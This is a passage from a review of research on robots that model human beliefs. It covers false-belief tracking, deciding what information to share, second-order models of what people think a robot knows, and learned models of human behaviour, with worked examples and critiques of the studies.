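Even when a mismatch matters, the robot does not always have to mention it. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) describes a person and a robot who sort cubes from two tables into two boxes, one for each table. While the person is at the other table, the robot puts a cube in one of the boxes. If the boxes are transparent, the person will see which one when they return. If the boxes are opaque, the robot can tell the person, wait for them to ask, or keep back another cube and put it in the same box while the person is watching. The planner chooses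 between these options beforehand and ignores false beliefs that do not affect the task.

### An object moved while the person is away

Suppose Nadia leaves the scissors in the left drawer, next to the tape, and goes to answer the door. While she is away, her son moves the scissors to the right drawer. The robot sees this and updates its own record of where the scissors are, but not its record of where Nadia believes they are. She comes back and opens the left drawer.

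Until then, the robot assigned equal probabilities to Nadia wanting the scissors and wanting the tape. We assume that 95 per cent of the time, people open the drawer where they expect to find what they want. The robot's conclusion should depend on whether Nadia knows about the move.

| What the robot assumes | Chance of opening the left drawer if she wants scissors | Chance if she wants tape | Resulting probability that she wants scissors |
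|---|---|---|---|
| She knows the scissors have moved | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| There is a 20% chance that she saw the move | 77% | 95% | 45% |
| She did not see the move | 95% | 95% | 50% |

A robot without the second record would be almost certain that Nadia wanted tape. With it, the robot correctly infers nothing from her choice, since she would have opened the same drawer either way. If it tells her where the scissors are, her next move will probably show which she wants. If she came for the tape, she will only have heard one unnecessary sentence.

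### How well the record matches what people believe

Kolb and colleagues tested their program in a simulated house, where a person left everything tidy and came back to find most of the objects in new places. The robot followed the person from room to room and estimated where the person thought each object was, with an average error of 0.36 metres. The simulator caused some of this error, since errors of up to 0.25 metres appeared even when nothing had moved.

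This is a good result, but the simulated person noticed everything in view and matched objects to memories exactly as the robot did. The researchers also ran the program on a physical robot but did not report its accuracy.

*Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams* (Kolb and Feigh, 2024) earlier compared this kind of record with real people's answers. Thirty people made soup with a simulated robot in a computer game that showed them only part of the kitchen. The game paused every 30 seconds for them to answer two questions, such as where the closest tomato was. Even when the robot could see the whole kitchen, its predictions of their answers scored only 55 to 75 per cent on average.

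In this game, the true state of the kitchen matched people's answers almost exactly as well as the robot's record of their beliefs did, so the record added very little. Kolb and Feigh suggest that people quickly saw the changes that mattered but did not always remember them. The robot's record was based on what had been in view, so it could not show what people had forgotten.

### From a hidden ball to a study with people

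The largest of these studies with people grew out of a simpler demonstration in *Bayesian Theory of Mind for False Belief Understanding in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi, 2023). A humanoid robot called Pepper watched one actor put a ball in a box and another actor move it to a second box. The first actor then went to the original box. If this actor had been out of the room during the move, Pepper pointed to the ball's new location. If the actor had watched the move, Pepper inferred that they did not want the ball. *Where is My Favourite Toy?* (2024), by the same researchers, extended the model to two simulated people and two toys in several rooms. The researchers set by hand how strongly beliefs should shift after an unexpected change.

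Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025), in *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?*, developed this into a program called Hierarchical Bayesian Theory of Mind. Like Baker and colleagues' model, it infers a person's wants and beliefs together. It keeps a probability for each way the person might think the toys are arranged, and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule as the person observes more. Planning for every combination of position and belief would take too much computation, so the program divides the task into collecting and delivering each toy. It learns plans for these steps by trial and error, both for someone who wants the ball first and for someone who wants the teddy bear first. It then uses the plans to estimate which toy the person prefers and where they think each toy is.

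The researchers first tested the program on two scripted cases. In both, a user asked for the ball, and the robot found the bear in its place and told the user. When the user then sent the robot to the other location, the program inferred that the user now knew about the swap. When the user ignored the message and told the robot to pick up the toy in front of it, the program assumed that the user was still mistaken until they could see the robot carrying the bear. In both cases, the program correctly inferred that the user preferred the ball.

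In the main study, 110 online participants tidied a virtual room with a simulated robot that looked like the film character Wall-E. They first saw where the ball and the bear were. Fog then hid the room, the program swapped the toys' positions, and the robot asked whether to start with the object on the left or the right. Each participant interacted with one of four versions of the robot.

| Version | What the robot did |
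|---|---|
| Beliefs and choice | Went to the chosen place, said that someone seemed to have moved the toys, and asked which one to pick up |
| Beliefs only | Said that someone seemed to have swapped the toys, and picked up the one it had reached |
| Choice only | Went to the chosen place and said it was picking up the object the person had suggested |
| Neither | Went to the other place and said it was picking up the object |

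Afterwards, people rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood what the robot was doing, how well they could predict its next move, and how closely its behaviour matched their expectations. Angelopoulos and colleagues combined these ratings, with nearly equal weights, into a transparency score. Their only measure of false beliefs was a rating of how much the robot had helped people understand the changes in the room. They did not ask people where they thought the toys were.

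Both versions that mentioned the swap scored significantly higher than the other two on transparency and on help with understanding the changes. The paper gives no effect sizes, but they can be roughly estimated from its test statistics if the groups were of similar size. Transparency was about 1.1 standard deviations higher for "beliefs and choice" than for "choice only", and about 1.2 higher than for "neither", both large differences. The version people met accounted for about a quarter of the variation in their ranked ratings of help with understanding the changes. Trust was highest for "beliefs only", but the difference was significant only in comparison with "neither", at about 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations.

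Modelling people's beliefs probably did not cause these differences. The messages came from a script, and a robot with no model of the person could have announced the swap to everyone. The question about whether the robot helped people understand the changes largely measures whether they noticed the announcement. The "choice only" robot also said it was picking up the suggested object when it had found the other toy, which would confuse anyone. A better test would let some participants watch the swap. A robot that tracked beliefs would say nothing to them, while one that announced every change would still tell them about it.

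The two versions that took beliefs into account did not differ significantly. But with about 27 people per version, the study would probably have missed any difference smaller than three-quarters of a standard deviation, so it is unclear whether asking people which toy they want adds anything to telling them about the swap.

### Choosing what is worth saying

*Theory of Mind Based Assistive Communication in Complex Human Robot Cooperation* (Buehler, Adamy and Weisswange, 2021) argues that a robot would annoy and distract people if it told them everything it knows instead of tracking their beliefs, because they already know some of this information and don't need the rest.

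Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *GOMA*, propose a way to choose. GOMA, short for Goal-Oriented Mental Alignment, predicts what the person will do now and what they would do after hearing a particular fact. The more the fact would change their plan, the more it is worth mentioning:

value of sharing a fact = KL(plan after hearing it ‖ plan before) − C

C is the penalty for speaking, and silence has a value of zero. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. For each action, the robot divides the new probability by the old one, takes the logarithm, and multiplies the result by the new probability. It then adds up these values for all the actions. If the plan stays the same, the divergence is zero.

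Suppose the robot knows that Nadia wants the scissors. There is a 95 per cent chance that she will open the left drawer if the robot says nothing, and a 95 per cent chance that she will open the right one if it tells her about the move. The divergence is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.95), or about 2.65. Because this exceeds C, which is set to 1, the robot speaks. If it knows that she wants tape, the message would not change her plan, so it stays silent. If it thinks she is equally likely to want either, it averages her possible plans and gets a divergence of 0.83, so it also stays silent, although it would speak if C were 0.5.

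The robot can use the same calculation to decide whether to ask a question, by working out how much the answer would change its own plan. In practice, GOMA samples many goals and beliefs the person might have, and a language model turns the chosen message into a sentence.

The formula measures how much a plan changes, not how much it improves. If there were a second pair of scissors in the left drawer, telling Nadia about a slightly sharper pair on the right could change her plan completely but barely help her. Ying and colleagues use the change in plan as a substitute because a message's effect on the whole task is hard to calculate directly.

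Researchers tested GOMA in VirtualHome, a household simulator, on 25 scenarios such as setting a table or loading a dishwasher. The person and the assistant each saw only part of the home. With GOMA, they finished in about 20 steps on average, while a simulated person working alone needed about 56 per cent more. GOMA also did significantly better than an assistant that never spoke, one based on a large language model, and one that mentioned objects the person didn't know about, relevant or not. In a separate cooking game, an assistant that reported every completed step and regularly asked about progress scored worse overall than one that said nothing, once the score included a penalty for messages.

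Twelve people then did household tasks in the simulator, once alone and once with each assistant. GOMA again saved the most steps and received the best ratings. The assistant that mentioned irrelevant objects was no more useful than a silent one, because people began to ignore it. Although the group was small, this is good evidence that what a robot says should depend on the person's goal. It is weaker evidence for the value of tracking beliefs, because the assistant that people ignored also tracked what they did not know. Ying and colleagues did not test an assistant that knew the goal but did not consider the person's beliefs.

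### Work since GOMA

*Pragmatic Embodied Spoken Instruction Following in Human-Robot Collaboration with Theory of Mind* (2024) deals with spoken instructions that the robot cannot hear clearly. It assumes that the person and the robot can both see the whole situation, so false beliefs about the room do not arise.

*MindHelper* is closer to GOMA's problem, since its robot has to watch a simulated home and decide when a false belief or unstated goal means someone needs help. Its program keeps a table of where each object is and where each person thinks it is. It stepped in at the right time in about 36 per cent of the cases that needed help and successfully completed 14 per cent of its tasks. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that newer ones have since overtaken, stepped in at the right time in 11 per cent of cases and completed 4 per cent of tasks. Most of the models tested usually left people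 alone when they needed no help, but mainly because the models rarely did anything.

When the researchers removed the belief table, their program completed no tasks. This shows that the program depends on the table, but a program designed to work without one might still succeed. *Where Do You Mean?* (2026) describes a more precise test for robots that cooperate with each other. The test replays a failed handover from the same moment with the same message, and changes only whether the robot choosing what to do next uses its old or revised belief.

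### What belief tracking adds to value alignment

Knowing about a false belief keeps the robot from treating a person's mistake as a preference, as with the commander's outdated map. If a commander rejects a detour to a suspicious device because they think another scout has already checked it, the robot can correct them and learn only from their second answer, which will reflect what they want.

The scout cannot learn from the correction alone how much the commander cares about bombs. GOMA must also be given the person's goal or infer it before it can identify the relevant beliefs, and in the household tests the researchers gave it the list of possible goals. Participants thought GOMA understood their goals and the language-model assistant did not, although both inferred goals by the same method. GOMA seemed to understand better because it mentioned things useful for the person's goal. People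 may therefore be poor judges of how well a robot has understood what they want.

### Where belief tracking goes wrong

The robot can be wrong about what the person saw. Kolb and colleagues' robot assumes that people look where their bodies are facing, but Nadia may have glanced over her shoulder as her son opened the drawer. If she knows about the move and the robot estimates that she doesn't, it will learn nothing from an informative choice. The robot can also miss events itself. In Kolb and Feigh's game, a person put down a plate where the robot could not see it, so both the robot's record and its estimate of the person's beliefs still placed the plate in the person's hands. Such errors would do less harm if the robot estimated the probability that the person noticed something instead of recording a yes or no.

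People also learn about things they have not seen. Nadia's son may have called out that he had moved the scissors, or she may have guessed it from the paper snippets on the floor. Someone who comes home to a wrecked living room will not expect the kitchen to be tidy, but a robot that follows the simple rules will assume that they do until they look inside. Shekhar and colleagues address part of this problem with a planner that accounts for what the person might imagine the robot did while they were away. If the person returns to find a cube missing from the table, the planner predicts that they will conclude it is in one of the boxes.

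It is harder to tell what a person believes from hearsay, because the robot may not have heard what was said and the person may not have believed it. GOMA assumes that people accept whatever it tells them. When a user ignored the robot's message, Angelopoulos and colleagues' program was more cautious and waited for further evidence before concluding that the user had changed their mind.

Even with an accurate record, the robot can interrupt too often. Kolb and colleagues tested several ways of choosing which misplaced objects to mention before activities such as cooking or doing the laundry. When their language model considered all the objects together, it found 86 per cent of the relevant ones, but only 56 per cent of its choices were relevant. When it considered each object separately, it found only 41 per cent of the relevant objects, but 77 per cent of its choices were relevant.

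They prefer the second method because they expect people to mind wrong suggestions more than missing ones. That seems right when the object is a pair of scissors. Hellou and colleagues suggest that a robot could also keep patients from taking the wrong medicine. In that case I would accept many unnecessary warnings to prevent one mistake, as long as patients did not start to ignore the warnings.

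## Estimating what the person thinks the robot knows

People can have false beliefs about the robot as well as about the scissors. A commander who has approved two detours to suspicious devices may assume the scouts now know how much bombs matter, and stop teaching them. This is too soon if the scouts still think the commander may simply like exploring. A commander who wrongly thinks the scouts have learned nothing will keep repeating the same lesson.

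To notice either mistake, a robot needs a second-order model, an estimate of what the person thinks the robot believes or wants. For example, a first-order model might contain "the commander cares most about bombs", and a second-order model might add "the commander thinks the scouts already know this".

### Why people misjudge what a robot has learned

People can't see a robot's estimates, so they judge its progress by its behaviour. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 papers on people teaching robots. In some of the studies, the robot followed a script and learned nothing from the person, but its gaze and quick responses made it look as if it was learning. People exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing for it.

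A robot can also seem to understand less than it does. *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2025) gives the example of a person teaching a robot to sort cards into three piles. The teacher has been focusing on Pile 1 when the robot comments on Pile 3. The robot may have moved on because it already understands Pile 1, but the teacher may conclude that it has not been following and start again.

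*Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019) notes that people have trouble knowing when to stop teaching, and that most ways of checking what a robot has learned require them to interrupt the lesson and test it. Misjudging what the robot knows affects what it learns. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2019) lists ambiguous demonstrations and situations the teacher never demonstrates among the common failures of teaching. A teacher who thinks the robot has understood has little reason to clarify the ambiguous demonstrations or add the missing ones.

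One remedy is to ask people what they are trying to teach. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) did this with 150 people who taught a virtual robot to solve a puzzle. A language model compared each person's stated intention with what the robot had learned from the lesson. Feedback based on this comparison led to significantly better teaching than feedback on the robot's performance or no feedback.

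The paper's mismatch score is one minus the share of learned concepts that the teacher intended to teach. In one example, a teacher wants to show different shapes and colours but chooses pieces from which the robot learns only about colours. The paper gives this lesson a mismatch of 0.5, although its formula would give 0, because the teacher did intend the one concept that the robot learned. The 0.5 is more useful because a score has to count the concepts that the teacher intended and the robot missed. Those are the concepts that the teacher is likely to think the robot has understood when it hasn't.

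### Beliefs about beliefs

Asking takes time in every lesson, so researchers have also tried to estimate what the person thinks. Many of them start from the interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, first published in 2005. An ordinary POMDP keeps a probability for each possible state of the world. An I-POMDP keeps one for each combination of a state and a model of the other agent:

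interactive state = (state of the world, model of the other agent)

The model can contain the other agent's beliefs, which can contain a model of the first agent, and so on. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi make the problem computable by fixing the number of levels. At level 0, an agent has beliefs only about the world and treats everyone else's actions as noise. At level 1, it also has beliefs about level 0 models of the other agent, and at level 2, about level 1 models. In the soup-or-salad kitchen, a level 0 robot might give salad an 80 per cent probability. A level 1 person estimates that figure, and a level 2 robot estimates the person's estimate.

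After each step, the agent uses each model it is considering to predict what the other agent would have done and seen, and how what it saw would have changed its beliefs. The agent then raises the probability of the combinations that fit its own observations. The framework assumes that agents cannot see or directly change each other's beliefs, so a robot can correct a person's beliefs about it only by doing or saying something the person notices.

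### When the person has to guess the robot's belief

The CIRL solutions described earlier avoid this nesting by assuming that the person can see the robot's belief. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, consider that unrealistic and give their simulated person an estimate of the belief instead. The person still follows the noisy-choice rule from Fisac and colleagues' version, but with this estimate, written *b̂*, in place of the belief. Suppose Nadia is cooking with the robot and wants soup. She can get on with cooking if she thinks the robot expects soup, but she should first do something to correct it if she thinks it expects salad. When *b̂* is wrong, she will correct the robot when it already expects soup or fail to correct it when it doesn't.

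The simulated person updates *b̂* with a particle filter, a method that keeps a large set of guesses and replaces the bad ones with copies of the good ones. Each guess, or particle, is a belief the robot might have. Li and colleagues use 100 particles and repeat these steps:

1. Predict: update every particle as the robot would have updated its belief after the last pair of actions.
2. Weight: give each particle a weight equal to the probability that a robot with that belief would take the action it has just taken.
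3. Resample: draw a new set of 100 particles, copying those with high weights and dropping those with low ones.

Suppose half of Nadia's particles represent the robot as giving salad a probability of 80 per cent, a quarter 99 per cent and a quarter 30 per cent. The robot picks up spinach, which it would do only if it thought salad more likely than soup, so the 30 per cent particles get a weight of zero and disappear. Nadia then waits, to show that she does not want salad. If the robot interprets waiting as the pragmatic robot did earlier, the prediction step lowers the 80 per cent particles to 17 per cent and the 99 per cent particles to 83 per cent. If the robot then reaches for more spinach, only the 83 per cent particles remain. Nadia has learned that the robot was surer of salad than she had thought and that she needs to give it a stronger hint.

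As in this example, Li and colleagues' robot always takes the action it rates highest. It may therefore behave the same way whether it is 51 or 99 per cent sure of salad, so a single action reveals its belief only roughly.

The simulated person runs the particle filter, and the robot does not know *b̂*. Li and colleagues have the robot use its own belief instead when it interprets the person's actions, because they expect the two to match eventually. The robot therefore still reasons as if the person could see its belief. This matters most at the start, when the person's estimate is likely to be furthest from the robot's actual belief.

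The published equations also don't show how the particles produce a new *b̂*. The step that should do this multiplies the old estimate by the same number for every recipe, so the number cancels when the probabilities are rescaled and the estimate stays the same. The program presumably does something else, such as averaging the particles.

### What the simulations found

Li and colleagues tested the method in a kitchen where both players choose ingredients and on a grid where they collect rewards. They compared it with three others, including one that allowed for noise in the person's behaviour but ignored the person's beliefs about the robot. With the new method, the robot became more confident of the person's true goal, and in the kitchens with eight and ten recipes the pair earned the highest average reward.

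In a separate test, they varied the rationality coefficient β over 500 steps in the kitchen. The robot began by assigning equal probability to every recipe, while the person began with a random estimate of the robot's beliefs.

| β | When the person's estimate came to match the robot's belief |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | It kept fluctuating and did not settle |
| 1 | About step 260 |
| 5 | About step 140 |
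| 10 | About step 80 |

At β = 0.5 the person acts so randomly that the robot learns little and often updates in the wrong direction. Its actions then give the person a poor idea of what it believes, so the person's next attempt to teach it is worse.

The person and the robot agreed soonest at β = 10, but the robot was less confident of the person's true goal than at β = 5. Li and colleagues suggest that highly rational people choose fewer actions that teach the robot. This is hard to reconcile with Fisac and colleagues' kitchen task, where the success rate kept rising with β. Li and colleagues averaged only ten runs in one environment, and their method involves more approximation, so highly rational people may not generally leave the robot less confident.

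An example shows, without the simulation, that shared beliefs do not guarantee shared goals. Suppose Nadia wants soup, but the robot is sure she wants salad. If she knows this, her estimate of its belief is perfect, but the robot is still wrong about her goal. Her knowledge helps only if an available action would distinguish soup from salad and she takes it. If both recipes began with the same four ingredients, she would have no way to correct the robot until the fifth.

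The number of steps is a bigger obstacle to practical use. At five seconds a step, 260 steps would take nearly 22 minutes, while Nadia could have said "soup" in one step. The scouts' game lasted only about 16 rounds. Li and colleagues' main comparisons used β = 1 and stopped after 200 steps, so the person's estimate may not have settled by then unless it started closer to the truth than it did in the separate test.

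The person was also simulated and knew how the robot chose its actions and revised its beliefs. Real people are unlikely to track 100 versions of a robot's belief. A designer could spare them the effort by having the robot show or state its belief, as the scouts did when they explained their current weights.

### A learner that allows for its teacher's biases

Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, built a learner that uses its second-order model to decide what to tell the teacher. The learner is a program on a screen, and the task is a version of the card game with two bins. Each card has a colour, a fill, a number and a shape, with three possible values for each. A rule picks one of these features and assigns one value to each bin, such as red to the first and blue to the second. Cards with the third value, green in this example, can go in either bin. There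 are 24 possible rules. The teacher places one card at a time, the learner comments, and the session ends when the teacher correctly says that the learner knows the rule.

The learner has a second-order model. It assigns probabilities to the possible rules and to several models of the teacher, each of which includes an estimate of what the learner believes. A first-order model would add nothing in this game because the teacher knows the rule, so estimating what the teacher believes about it is the same as estimating the rule.

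The teacher models allow for two biases. The first is the representativeness heuristic, where people judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles what they have in mind. A teacher with the colour rule in mind keeps placing red and blue cards and forgets to rule out the other features. If every red card has also shown diamonds, the learner cannot tell whether red or diamonds matter, and a red oval would help far more than another red diamond. The second is confirmation bias, where people look for what they already expect. A teacher with this bias waits for the learner to mention red and blue, and may take a comment about diamonds as a sign that the learner has not understood.

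Callaghan and colleagues represent both biases with the same formula, which makes an observation seem more likely the more it resembles the rule. The representativeness heuristic distorts the teacher's idea of what the learner infers from the cards, while confirmation bias distorts what the teacher infers from the learner's comments. The teacher models differ in how strong these distortions are. To detect a bias, the learner uses each model to predict the next card and raises the probability of the models that predicted correctly.

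The learner can make two kinds of statement. A confidence statement begins with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if" and names a feature or value where an answer would teach the learner a lot. An understanding statement mentions what the teacher seems to want the learner to know and names another possibility the learner has not ruled out, such as the rule being about fill instead of shape.

The learner adds an understanding statement when its own belief differs enough from the belief it thinks the teacher attributes to it. If it is 60 per cent sure that the rule is about colour but estimates that the teacher thinks it is 95 per cent sure, the gap is 35 percentage points. The learner weights each gap by the probability of the teacher model that produced it and by how likely it thinks the teacher is to be teaching that feature. It speaks if the sum of the weighted gaps exceeds a threshold.

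In simulations, the learner ended up assigning 99 per cent probability to the correct teacher model when the teacher was biased and 90 per cent when the teacher was unbiased. With the unbiased teacher, it also raised a false alarm in the fifth round, suggesting that the teacher wanted it to associate the first bin with squiggles when the rule was diamonds.

### The study with real teachers

Callaghan and colleagues recruited 35 people and analysed results from 30, each of whom taught three versions of the learner in person. The full version could add an understanding statement to its confidence statement. The other two never made understanding statements but sometimes made two confidence statements. One did this when the second-order model would have had the learner say more, and the other did it at random moments. Teachers earned a bonus of up to a dollar for ending the session as soon as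 the learner knew the rule.

The researchers compared each card with the most informative card the teacher could have placed. After a pair of statements, people chose significantly more informative cards with the full version than with either of the other two. After a single statement, both versions that used the second-order model for timing did better than the version with random timing. So both the timing and the wording of the statements seem to have helped.

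People rated the usefulness of the full version's comments at 3.62 on average, compared with 3.14 for each of the others. There was weaker evidence that they needed fewer cards to finish with the full version. The difference between the three versions was not quite significant (p < 0.082), although in a direct comparison people needed fewer cards with the full version than with the one that had the same timing. Sessions took about as long with every version, and people were no more confident with the full version that the learner was learning or that they understood what it knew. Many said they found the three versions equally easy to teach or could not tell them apart.

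The second-order model improved what people taught more clearly than it improved their judgement of what the learner knew and when to stop teaching. Teachers placed as many unnecessary cards after the full version had learned the rule as after the other versions had. With the full version, they tried to end the session too early slightly less often, but that difference was not significant either.

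The understanding statements may also have worked simply because they told teachers which kind of card to place next, for example by saying that the rule could still concern fill. A learner with no model of its teacher could give much the same hint by naming its two most likely rules, but the study did not test such a learner. The study also did not separately measure the teachers' biases, so we do not know whether the people the learner treated as biased really were.

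### Choosing what to say about a plan

A robot can also use a second-order model when it already has a goal and the person needs to know what it is doing. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, propose a "mirror agent model" for this. The robot has one model of its own beliefs, goals and plans and a second model, of the same form, for what the person thinks they are. It measures the gap between the two by cross-entropy, which in the simple case where the robot has settled on one plan is:

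gap = −log(probability that the person gives to the robot's actual beliefs, goal and plan)

The gap is zero if the person is certain of the truth. The robot calculates how much each possible statement would reduce the gap and chooses the one that reduces it most.

Suppose a warehouse robot could have three goals, each with its own plan, and the person thinks all three equally likely. The gap is −ln(1/3), or 1.10. Saying "I will go to the central corridor" leaves the gap unchanged if every plan passes through the corridor. Saying "I will exit from the bottom door" reduces it to 0.69 if two of the plans end there. Saying "I will grab a red circle" removes it if only the robot's actual plan includes one. A false statement never helps, because it lowers the probability of the actual plan to zero.

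Ten people tested the method on a screen. They read a robot's planned actions one at a time and guessed which of three goals it had. When the robot began with the most informative actions, 85 per cent of their answers were correct after seeing a fifth of the plan, or about two actions. They needed half the plan to do as well when they read it backwards, and almost all of it when they read it in the normal order.

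Reading the plan backwards works fairly well because the last actions usually achieve the goal and tend to be the most informative. That suggests an even simpler method, having the robot state its goal, which Persiani and Hellström did not test. All their participants began equally ignorant of the robot's goal, so the experiment does not show whether their method can adapt to what a particular person already believes.

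The same reasoning can guide what the robot does. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026), Persiani and Hellström have a robot choose actions that make its goal easy for an observer to recognise. A robot heading for one of two neighbouring doors might swing out to one side early on. This makes the plan less efficient, and the researchers found that they had to limit the loss. In some tasks, the robot could do little to make its goal clearer.

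### What each method assumes about the person

| | Li and colleagues | Callaghan and colleagues (2026) | Mirror model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person has to estimate | What the robot thinks the person wants | What the learner knows about the rule | The robot's beliefs, goal and plan |
| What changes the modelled estimate | The robot's actions | The cards and the learner's comments | The robot's statements |
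| What the person already knows | How the robot learns and chooses actions | The rule | What the robot can do and how it plans |
| How people depart from ideal reasoning | Noisy choices | Two biases, in an assumed form | Not modelled |
| Real people tested | None | 30 analysed | 10 |

The mirror model predicts what the person should think after each statement but never checks the prediction. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, call this an open-loop model. Li and colleagues' robot does not check the person's estimate either. If Nadia was not listening when the robot announced its plan, an open-loop model will still record that she knows the plan. Callaghan and colleagues' learner is closer to a closed-loop model, because it compares its models of the teacher with the cards the teacher places.

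Brooks and Szafir tested how much a person's actions reveal about what they expect from a robot. Online participants moved a character past a simulated robot, knowing in advance whether it would stand still, move at random, head for a fixed place or chase them. Using the paths of 92 people, a program correctly identified 45 per cent of the time which behaviour they expected, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It mostly confused behaviours that were equally safe to walk past. Allowing for these expectations did not clearly improve its predictions of where people were going.

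This is a modest result for an easy case, since expecting a robot to chase you has an obvious effect on where you walk. A person's belief that a robot has understood "bombs" but not "exploration" would probably show much less in their behaviour. A robot that is unsure whether someone has misjudged it may do better to ask.

### How computation grows with each level

If an agent considers *M* models at each level, solving an I-POMDP with *l* levels takes roughly as much work as solving *M*ˡ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models, that is 10 POMDPs at level 1, 100 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, measured the growth in a small game where two agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors. With 500 particles at each level, one belief update took 0.15 seconds at level 1 and 2 minutes 23 seconds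 at level 2. A current computer would be much faster than their Pentium 4, but the nearly thousandfold increase comes mostly from the nesting.

Each of the three methods avoids most of this computation. Li and colleagues' robot replaces the person's estimate with its own belief. Callaghan and colleagues use the I-POMDP only to track beliefs, not to plan ahead, and have just 24 rules to consider. They say the approach still needs too much computation to handle more complex tasks. The mirror model considers only one chain of beliefs, but it compares every possible selection of actions to mention. There are 36 ways to choose two actions from a plan of nine, but 376,992 ways to choose five from a plan of 36.

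Training neural networks in advance can reduce the computation needed during an interaction. Jha, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, trained networks to suggest which hypotheses were worth checking. In one of their simulations, an observer has to decide whether Bob is helping or hindering Alice, which depends on what Bob thinks Alice is trying to build. There are 90 combinations of goals, but checking six suggestions was about as accurate as checking all 90. The network's guesses about Alice's goal were right only 17 per cent of the time, which was enough because the program then tested them by planning. However, the training examples came from simulated agents that reasoned exactly as the model assumed. For a robot that interacts with real people, designers would need examples of how people reason, or would have to assume that people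 reason like the simulated agents.

*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) reduces planning time, part of which grows only in proportion to the number of levels. It does this by predicting the other agent's behaviour as if that agent could observe the situation fully. This can work well when the other agent has good sensors. It is much less suitable for finding out whether a person has misjudged what the robot knows, because a person who could see everything would not make that mistake.

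## Sources of the human model and the data each needs

The scouts and the programs that watched the gem mazes needed few observations because they started with a human model. Designers can write such a model by hand, train it on recorded behaviour, or take it from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text.

| Source of the human model | Before the robot meets the user | While it works with the user |
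|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | Designers supply the goals, ways to measure them, starting probabilities and a choice rule | A few actions or answers, and often a lot of planning |
| Trained on behaviour | Recordings of people or simulated agents, and computing time for training | A few actions, and usually little computing |
| Pretrained language model | A huge body of text, which another company has usually collected and paid to train on | A description of what the person did or said, and repeated calls to a large model |

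### Models that designers write themselves

A hand-built model relies on its designers' knowledge instead of data. If a new commander also wanted the scouts to stay quiet, the designers would have to add noise as a fifth goal, decide how to measure it, write a program to predict how noisy each route would be, and lower the starting weights from 25 to 20 per cent. They would have to do similar work for the next task.

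Some hand-built models also use data from earlier studies of people. Bhat and Shi's typical weights and the settings of Milli and Dragan's pragmatic robot come from such studies.

The main limit is the need to list the possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues note that earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Their own Minecraft task had more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible building plans, too many to list.

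### Networks that learn how others behave

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, wanted a program to learn how others behave without a designer specifying how they make choices. Their network, ToMnet, was trained on the behaviour of simulated characters that moved around an 11 × 11 grid and collected objects. One part turns a character's earlier runs into a short list of numbers that describes the character. Another part summarises what the character has done so far in the current run. A third part uses both summaries to predict the character's next move, the object it will take and the squares it will visit.

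With characters it had never seen, the complete network gave the actual next move a typical probability of about 48 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for a version with neither summary.

The simplest experiment shows why a single observation can be so informative. Each character had fixed probabilities of going up, down, left or right, or staying put. In one population, nearly every character made the same move almost every time, while characters in another population mixed their moves. The best estimate of the chance that a character will make a particular move is:

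(times seen making it + α) / (total moves seen + 5α)

Here α is 0.01 for the predictable population and 3 for the varied one. After seeing a character go left once, an observer should give "left" a probability of 1.01/1.05, or 96 per cent, in the predictable population and 4/16, or 25 per cent, in the varied one.

After training on a population of characters, ToMnet came close to the right answers without being given this formula. It could infer a lot from one move because it had already learned how consistent the characters were. For the same reason, a network trained on the predictable population would make far too confident predictions about a character from the varied one. Rabinowitz and colleagues confirmed that the network predicted characters from the population it was trained on better than those from others.

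ToMnet needed a lot of training data to acquire that background knowledge. In most of the experiments, it trained on two million batches of 16 examples, or 32 million in total, which matches the number of samples given in Mao and colleagues' review. Many of the characters were also neural networks. The researchers trained 660 of them for more than 100 million steps each, or over 66 billion steps in total. Nobody could record nearly that many steps from people, though a computer can simulate them.

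ToMnet also learned to allow for false beliefs. In one task, a character saw the object it wanted, walked away to reach another square, and then went back. Sometimes the objects swapped places before it returned. If the character was too far away to see the swap, ToMnet correctly predicted that it would return to the object's old place. ToMnet made much the same predictions even when trained without swaps, although its estimates of how far each character could see were less certain than they should have been.

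Getting the network to state what a character believed was harder. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the characters to report where they thought each object was, and used these reports as the correct answers. They doubt that the method will scale in this form, because people don't continually report their beliefs.

### Using the robot's own beliefs as training data

A robot has no direct access to a person's beliefs, so Bianco and Ognibene (2022), in *Robot Learning Theory of Mind through Self-Observation*, used the robot's own beliefs as training data. Their simulated robot searches a grid for a target, can see only the 5 × 5 squares around it, and keeps a probability for each place where the target might be. A separate network trains on recordings of these searches and the stored probabilities, and learns to predict what a searcher believes and where the target is. When the network is later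 applied to another agent, it receives only that agent's movements and surroundings as input.

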